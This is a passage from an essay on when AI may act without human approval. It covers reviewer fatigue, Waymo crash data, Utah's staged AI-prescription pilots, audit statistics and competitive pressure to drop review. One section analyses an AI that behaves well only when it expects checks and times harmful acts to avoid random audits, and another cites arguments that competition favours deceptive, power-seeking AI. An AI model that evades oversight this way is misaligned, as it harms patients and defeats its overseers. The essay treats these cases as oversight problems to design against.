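If the agent made 200 similar errors a month, this reviewer could be missing about 55 to 108 of them. Estimating the reviewer's miss rate to within about five percentage points would take around 370 planted errors. If one item in 100 were a planted error, the reviewer would have to check 37,000 items, which at 30 seconds each is almost eight weeks of full-time work. A company can get a useful estimate for a whole team much sooner than for one person.

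Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Employers can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and identifying each one right after the reviewer's decision. Identifying them also stops anyone from acting on them. Choosing realistic errors is harder. A reviewer who catches planted errors in drug doses may still miss a plan that an AI has designed to look harmless.

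### Asking for fewer approvals

An agent that takes 400 actions an hour creates more work than one person can review:

400 actions × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes of review per hour

200 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 full-time reviewers

That assumes the reviewers never pause. If each spends 45 minutes of every hour reviewing, the agent needs 4.4 of them, so a company would have to hire five people to watch one agent. Most companies would instead let the reviewers work faster or have them review only some of the agent's work.

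If only 5% of the actions needed approval, one person could spend three minutes on each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and letting software handle whatever doesn't need human judgment. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with larger decisions.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions where people approved each action and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

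A reviewer who sees only the actions that a filter blocks cannot catch the errors it lets through. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and even a perfect reviewer of the blocked commands would have missed that 11%. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the actions that the filter allowed.

### The cost of keeping people capable

Augmentation relies on human judgment but can also weaken it, as AI suggestions appeared to do in Shi and colleagues' study. An organization that chooses augmentation should therefore have reviewers practice without AI, plant errors for them to find, and give them time to think. It also has to train newcomers, who may otherwise never learn to do the work without AI. If it isn't willing to fund these measures, it may end up paying for human reviewers who provide very little protection, even if having them meets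 a legal duty.

Delegation removes the routine approvals that people handle badly, but it still requires skilled people. They have to set the limits, investigate failures and take over when the system breaks down, and they will have had less practice than people who use AI as an adviser. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators. A company that counts all of its former reviewers' salaries as savings is probably overestimating what delegation will save.

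Training can't help when a failure unfolds faster than a person can respond. Bainbridge thought a plant that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

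## Deciding when an AI may act alone

A driverless car can fail within seconds, like the plant Bainbridge worried about. At 30 miles an hour it covers 44 feet a second, so it would travel 132 feet while a remote supervisor took three seconds to approve a swerve. To stay in charge of those decisions, a person has to be behind the wheel, so the choice is between a human driver and a software one. Driverless cars have now traveled enough miles to allow a comparison between the two.

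### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in five urban areas. Waymo publishes how many crashes its cars had and how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street. The approximate counts are:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
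|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The middle column depends on several choices of method. Waymo's crash figures come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

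Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to include crashes not reported to the police. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

Human and AI crash rates also need to be measured in the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same record as either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if the human rate counted crashes. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

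Three serious crashes is a small number. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, provided one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024, covering all companies. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, leaving 736. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 met that standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

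IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Results varied widely by city, with a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Unlike Waymo, IIHS did not adjust for neighborhoods, which may have made the cars look worse in dense cities. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

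Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured. Empty seats can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo car too, and airbag crashes fell by just as much.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison is with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A Waymo passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver, and Waymo knows of no public crash data for such drivers. It does cite a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims, even compared with people driving recent models. The evidence that these cars are safer than ordinary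 human drivers on city streets is strong, but it applies only to Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage.

### When human approval does harm

If an AI makes fewer mistakes than the person it would replace, keeping the person leads to more injuries. At the rates in the table, human drivers have about 310 more crashes with injuries than Waymo's cars for every 100 million miles driven. This is the strongest form of the argument for delegation, and Emanuel and his co-authors make much the same argument about medicine.

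Requiring human approval can also delay help or prevent it. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment often saves a patient's sight, but many patients never get to an eye specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, software that reads photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. It decides whether the patient should see a specialist or come back in a year, without needing a physician to interpret the image.

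Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the AI on 900 patients in primary care. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The system missed 13% of cases, but the alternative is often no examination. In a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination within six months.

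Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease and those percentages apply to them. The software would identify 870. A specialist who never made a mistake would identify only 220, because the other 780 would not turn up. A clinic that insisted on a specialist's judgment for everyone would get better readings but find far fewer cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, since a referral only helps patients who then go for treatment.

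Doctronic makes a similar case for its AI prescription refills in Utah, which cover 191 common drugs. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle says that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle has a product to sell, and people stop taking drugs for many reasons that a faster refill won't fix. Still, requiring a signature does some harm when a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for it.

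Human checks can also add errors. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus.

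A tired supervisor may be worse than none, because everyone else relaxes. IIHS distinguishes Waymo's cars from the partial automation in many private cars, which steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. Supervising is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. Partial automation makes a person responsible for a kind of watching that people do badly, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between human and machine driving.

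### Errors that every copy makes

The school bus problem had begun with a software update dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Earlier versions had the same rule but had never done this.

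*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, lists 3,067 affected vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Waymo recorded the first case on September 22, decided on a fix on October 30 and finished installing it on November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and there were no collisions.

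Human drivers make mistakes separately. If 3,000 of them each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake on a given day, they will make about three a day, and hardly ever more than ten. If 3,000 cars all run one program, and it has a one-in-1,000 chance of developing a fault on any day, the average is also three failures a day, but every car fails on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the rest. Hospitals and insurers can plan for the human pattern much more easily.

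Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction repairs every copy, while nobody can retrain 3,000 human drivers in two weeks. But whether the correction comes in time depends on whether people can survive and reverse the first failures. A car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody, which leaves time to correct the software. If an agent deletes a company's records and their backups, or publishes a secret, a later update can't undo the damage.

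The best-known argument for a firm limit is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They rank agents by how much control people give up, and the highest level is a system that can write and run its own code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that nobody should build the highest. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was false.

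This argument is persuasive about nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic and even a few minutes of human doubt could prevent it. It also counts against giving a general-purpose agent open-ended powers, because nobody can list in advance what it might do. It is much weaker against a retina camera that can give only two answers, or against Waymo's cars, which are autonomous in the ordinary sense but can't decide to do anything other than drive. The paper's conclusion is about the highest level of autonomy, while most practical decisions concern lower levels.

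### From approving every act to checking a sample

For those steps, companies and regulators have begun to settle on a staged approach, in which a system is given more freedom after it performs well under supervision. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health follows most of this approach. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will run for one year.

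| Step | What it involves | Utah's example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | List what the system may do, for whom, and what it must pass to a person | Acne creams for adults, from a fixed list |
| Compare error rates | Test the system against the people who do the job now | Agreement with clinicians, a weaker test |
| Approve each act | A person decides before anything happens | First 100 patients |
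| Review afterwards | The system acts, and a person checks every case soon after | Next 500 patients |
| Sample | A person checks some cases | A weekly sample |
| Withdraw | Return to an earlier step, or stop | Renewed review of every order after severe harm, in the refill pilots |

Defining the task is an important part of making an agent safe. Singapore's government framework for AI agents calls for human approval in four situations: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and any limit the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. A designer who sorts actions this way can let an agent work alone where mistakes do little harm and save people's attention for the rest.

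The AI's errors should be compared with those of the person who would otherwise do the job, working in the time that person would have. For acne creams, that might be a physician with ten minutes, or no physician at all if the patient can't afford one. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah relies instead on the AI's agreement with clinicians, so the error comparison is the weakest part of its procedure.

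The biggest change comes between the third and fourth steps, when the reviewer can no longer prevent an error and can only respond to it. Daily review works for a prescribed cream, because a physician who spots a bad choice the next morning can phone the patient before much harm is done. It would come too late for a bank transfer to a fraudster who empties the account within an hour. An act should move past the approval stage only if a reviewer can catch an error before it does much harm.

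For refills, a physician similarly checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible because a good record with one class is poor evidence about another.

The same reasoning applies to updates. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyze. This is a reasonable way to measure its overall effect on road safety, but a superb average from earlier releases could not show how the August 2025 release would behave near a school bus. Similarly, if Nolla replaced its model after 300 patients, the results from those patients would be evidence mainly about the old model. After a substantial update, the system should go back at least one step.

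Withdrawal works only if someone has decided beforehand what will trigger it and who can order it. Waymo's cars kept operating while its engineers worked on the school bus fault. Short of withdrawing them all, Waymo could have kept them away from schools at pick-up times until the fix was ready. Developers need the same power over systems they have not yet released. OpenAI, for example, paused training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

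### How much 100 good cases prove

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 patients and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because a system that fails occasionally will often get through 100 cases by luck. If *p* is the chance of a serious error in each case, and the cases are independent:

chance of no errors in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest plausible rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

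(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The same approximation gave the limit of 1 in 1,600 for the Kenyan trial. It gives a limit of about 3% with 100 cases and about 0.6% with 500.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

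The true rate may be far lower than these limits, and probably is for acne creams, since few of them can do serious harm. Utah's thresholds are good for catching a system that fails often, but they could not by themselves show that the rate is that low. For a drug where one serious error in 1,000 patients would be unacceptable, a company would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and it would have to start again after a major update.

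Even one serious error in 500 cases raises the highest plausible rate of such errors to about 0.95%, so a rule that excludes "isolated" errors defeats much of the trial's purpose.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, then 500 clean reviews provide about as much evidence as 300 perfect ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 1%. If they caught only about 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit would be above 4%. Planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch would show how large this correction should be.

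Sampling is slower still. Suppose a system issues 2,000 prescriptions a month with one serious error in every 1,000, and physicians audit 10% of them. The system will make an average of two serious errors a month, but the 200 audited cases will have only an 18% chance of including at least one. On average, it would take about five months to find the first. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might well reveal the problem sooner. A company can also find errors sooner by auditing unusual cases more heavily, alongside a random sample that keeps the estimated error rate unbiased.

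### When the system can tell that someone is checking

All of these limits depend on the checked cases being typical of the unchecked ones, which they usually are when errors are unintentional. Software that misjudges a rash does so whether or not a physician will look at the result, so its performance on reviewed cases is a good guide to its performance on the rest. Patients may change over time, and people may learn how to fool the system, but a company can watch for both.

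A system that behaves differently when it expects a check has two error rates. Suppose it never causes harm in reviewed cases but causes harm in 5% of the others. Physicians could review 500 cases and find no harm, and the formula would correctly put a very low limit on the error rate in reviewed cases. It would provide no information about the rate in unreviewed cases, however many cases the physicians reviewed.

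Such a system could easily track Utah's stages. Review of every case stops after a fixed number of patients, so a model with access to the rules could count patients to work out when that review ends. This risk is remote for software that picks creams from a list, but not for a general-purpose model that can detect when it is being tested.

Random audits help if people choose the cases after the system has acted and keep the choice secret, because the system then can't behave well only in the audited cases. If people audit 10% of cases, they have a 65% chance of auditing at least one of ten separate harmful acts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Audits work best against a system that misbehaves often and in ways that a physician would recognize.

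Auditing a sample of decisions works badly against an AI that waits for a chance to do harm. If it committed one harmful act in 100,000 cases, a 10% audit would have a 90% chance of missing that act and would almost certainly not catch it in time. An honest error that rare would be tolerable in most jobs, because it would happen at a random moment and usually do ordinary damage. A deliberate act could come when it would do the most damage, and thousands of copies of the AI could act at once. A low error rate is therefore a good reason to trust a system with many small decisions, but not with one enormous one.

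Protection against deliberate harm has to come mostly from limits on what the system can do, such as a fixed list of drugs, a spending cap or a lock that only people can open. These limits work whatever the system's aims are, provided it can't get around them. Evidence about those aims would help, but current tests can't provide enough to replace the limits.

### Being good at a decision and having the right to make it

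Even if a system passed every test of competence, whether it should decide could remain an open question. AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would hand authority over to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view pointed to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive much less, if at all.

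Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei favored letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical" situations. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

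Amodei responded the day the story appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei accused Axios of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

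Driving shows why the distinction is a good one. Everyone agrees that crashes are bad, so researchers can count them to find out who drives better. No similar count could show that an AI had divided a nation's income correctly, because people disagree about what a correct division would be. Driving also involves choices about values. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, even if they hold up traffic, because legislators put children's safety ahead of drivers' time. A car's software has to be able to follow that law, but it should not make a different choice, however well it drives. People can change the law if they come to dislike it.

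But many decisions fall between the two. An AI that decides which patients a hospital sees first is completing a task, but it is also deciding how long a child should wait compared with an old man. If AI systems took over benefit claims, bail decisions and school admissions one at a time, each might look like a task, but together they would make up a large part of government. Amodei's distinction works for judging one system at a time, but it needs a further rule about who sets the priorities within each task and who can take the task back from the AI.

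Other executives had already objected to the general idea. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

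Stated like this, the three men's positions are close. Amodei complained that some rivals used slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without building anything different, and OpenAI does sell agents that act for their users. Comparing words with practice is awkward for Anthropic too. Amodei wrote that his company did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say how much autonomy would be safe. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic states that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. People may still choose the goals and check the results, but somebody needs to say which of those jobs people will keep.

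In a lecture at Harvard in October, later published as *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the belief behind the argument, a widespread assumption in the industry that AI will take over the running of companies and governments. He said people hold this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they agree it would be good. He rejected it, partly because AI had so far displaced fewer workers than its believers would have predicted. That is weak reassurance about much more capable systems, and Ball accepted that he might be wrong. He conceded in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that if companies run by AI began to beat companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

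## Estimating the competitive pressure to delegate

Ball's concession depended on companies run by AI outcompeting companies run by people. If that happens, a firm that keeps people in charge may lose its customers, even if it has good reasons for doing so. The pressure to delegate depends on how much people slow the work down, what their review costs, and who pays for the mistakes they would have caught.

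Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known case that the pressure to delegate will be strong. Replying to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools. Agents would be worth more because they would not have to wait for slow human decisions, and they would become more capable because they could choose their own data, computations and experiments.

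### People as the slowest step

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the same rule that limits how much a language model can speed up a researcher who has to read what it writes. If people take up some share of the time a job needs, then:

largest speed-up from removing them = 1 ÷ (1 − their share of the time)

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions. Without the overseer, the program could run up to twice as fast, so a firm that kept the overseer would be at a crippling disadvantage. Gwern was therefore not very surprised that the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because its staff could not work out quickly enough what its software was doing.

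The incentive to drop human checks grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times as fast. If a later AI needs only 5 minutes, dropping the same check makes the job three times as fast. At that point a firm might prefer an AI that works without human checks, even if it is somewhat worse in other ways.

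Gwern added that buyers mostly want results rather than advice. For example, a driver uses a map to get somewhere, and would rather get there without driving.

Software companies now provide a good test of this argument. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees work with interactively were putting in six hours for every hour worked by a person. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted the tools, and human attention became the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out the study's estimates of how long an employee would need just to read what his or her agents write in a week:

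| Employee's work | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer's agents write about 6.4 million words a week, which would take more than 400 hours to read at the assumed speed of 250 words a minute. Nobody needs to read most of that, so sensible review would take less time than the table shows. But a person could not oversee the agents by reading everything they write.

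How much faster the work would go without people is less clear. *"An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for human input, whereas *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes the same figure as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends idle. If agents wait for 80% of the session, removing the waits could make it five times as fast. If waiting causes 80% of the delays and delays take up, for example, half the session, removing the waits could make it at most about 1.7 times as fast.

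Idle agents may not matter much. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer costs far less than an idle employee, and the company may have no use for five times as much code. Employees' behavior is better evidence of pressure to delegate. Some have built agents to sort through other agents' requests, and infrastructure staff spend 29% of their time managing agents and doing similar coordination work.

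Gwern's first argument has therefore held up well for software, but less well for aviation, another of his examples. He doubted that human pilots still made flights safer overall, yet airliners still carry them. He had accepted that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he insisted that the pressure to adopt them would always be there.

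### Agents that choose what to learn

Gwern considered his second argument more important. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can limit itself to answering questions. With enough training, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps it learn.

A program that chooses what to learn from can need far less data. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If someone picks the test temperatures at random, the program will need roughly 1,000 tests. If it picks them itself, it can test at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

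The same idea applies to much harder problems. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a program that only studies recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent that controls the arm can repeat the movements that came closest to working and improve on them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions people had never reached.

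Gwern listed many other choices a program could learn to make, including which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a question, and how to design the next version of itself. He also doubted that Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, was still one, because Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase usage and revenue, and the directions affect the road traffic that the program then measures.

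Events since 2016 have supported this argument less than the first. For several years, the greatest progress came from language models that learned to predict a more or less fixed collection of text, without choosing their data or acting on anything. Gwern's prediction looked better once companies began to train those models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

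AI agents now help to design their successors too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much these agents speed up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

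Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass that point and still get better research from the two together.

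People may remain useful longest in choosing research directions. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trial and error works badly on fuzzy tasks like these.

Even where Gwern is right, his second argument supports delegation less than it seems to. Most of the choices he listed happen inside a computer, either during training or while the program works out an answer. A program that decides how long to analyze an X-ray has no power to treat the patient, so a company can benefit from those choices and still require a physician's approval. The argument is much stronger for work in which the AI has to act to learn, such as running thousands of experiments, because approving each one would slow the learning as well as the work.

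### When dropping review pays

A small model shows when a firm will drop human review. To the firm, checking a decision is worth:

value of review = error rate × share of errors caught × loss the firm bears

The firm saves money by dropping review when review costs more than that. Suppose an online pharmacy pays a reviewer $6 to check each of its AI's decisions. The AI makes a serious error in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches half of them, and an uncaught error costs the pharmacy $400 in refunds and complaints:

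0.02 × 0.5 × $400 = $4

The pharmacy would spend $6 to save $4, so it drops the review and gains $2 per decision. But if the same error costs everyone affected $2,000 in total, including the patient, review is worth far more to society:

0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20

The pharmacy's $2 gain therefore costs society $14. The pharmacy would keep the reviewer only if it bore more than $600 of each loss ($6 ÷ 0.01), or 30% of the total, but it bears only $400, or 20%.

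This would happen even if the pharmacy had no competitors, but competition makes it harder for an owner to keep the reviewer anyway. On a million decisions a year, keeping the reviewer costs $2 million, and a rival that drops review can offer lower prices. If both pharmacies normally make a profit of $1.50 per decision, the one that keeps the reviewer will lose money.

Dropping review is sometimes right, though, as changing one number at a time shows:

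| Case | Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Value of a $6 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's view | 2% | 50% | $400 | $4 |
| Society's view | 2% | 50% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Society's view, better AI | 0.5% | 50% | $2,000 | $5 |
| Society's view, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 14% | $2,000 | $5.60 |

In the last two rows, review costs society more than it is worth. The 14% is close to the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's permission experiment. A firm that lets its reviewers get tired and careless can truthfully say that review isn't worth the money, even though better working conditions might have made it worthwhile.

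The model leaves out some costs on both sides. Reviewers delay good decisions and wrongly reverse some of them, which makes review less valuable. But review can also prevent rare disasters, which an average loss can obscure. Suppose one decision in 100 million would cause $1 billion of damage, and reviewers would catch half of these. That protection is worth $5 per decision to society. A firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than it has, so the same protection is worth at most 25 cents per decision to its owners. Fear of rare disasters is one of the brakes Gwern mentioned, but it is weak for a firm that would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

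### From firms to whole societies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument from single firms to populations of AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how many copies survive. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep the ones that do well. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favor systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power, whether or not anyone wanted those traits.

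Even a small growth advantage for AI systems that act without approval compounds over time. Suppose these systems make up 5% of the AI systems in an industry, and the ratio of their number to the number that wait for approval rises by 10% each quarter. The ratio starts at 1 to 19 and grows about 45-fold in ten years. By then, 70% of the systems act without approval, though no firm had to choose this outcome for the industry.

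The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that this looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have often chosen docile ones. Similarly, AI developers can keep obedient systems and discard aggressive ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

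That is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines. It is less reassuring about delegation, because independence from people is one of the traits customers pay for. Developers also have to judge which systems are obedient, and a system that hides its failures well can look more obedient than an honest one.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions could stop serving people even if no AI system tries to take power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, complain and shop elsewhere, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI does more of that work, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might neglect its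 citizens, as some oil-funded states do.

The effects can also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers can spend profits lobbying for rules that let them automate more, and AI-generated media can make the change seem normal. Each step may be profitable or convenient for the people who take it.

In an online discussion of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI systems what was going wrong and how to protect themselves. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power.

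Good advice would help, but it might not be enough. In the pharmacy example, everyone can know that review is worth $20 to society, and each firm still saves $2 by dropping it. The leaders of AI companies describe a similar position. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing down the most powerful models, but the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry coordinating, not on one company acting alone.

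Some early evidence bears on the labor part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Dominguez reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. This evidence is limited because these companies chose to use AI heavily, and because reduced hiring is far from a loss of political power. The more immediate concern, which Hochstein shares with Bainbridge, is where the next generation of experts will come from.

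### What the measures of delegation count

Several figures give an idea of how far delegation could go or has already gone, but they measure different things.

METR's time horizon measures the ability of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers work out how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year.

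A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work reliably for 27 hours. A simple version of the curve is:

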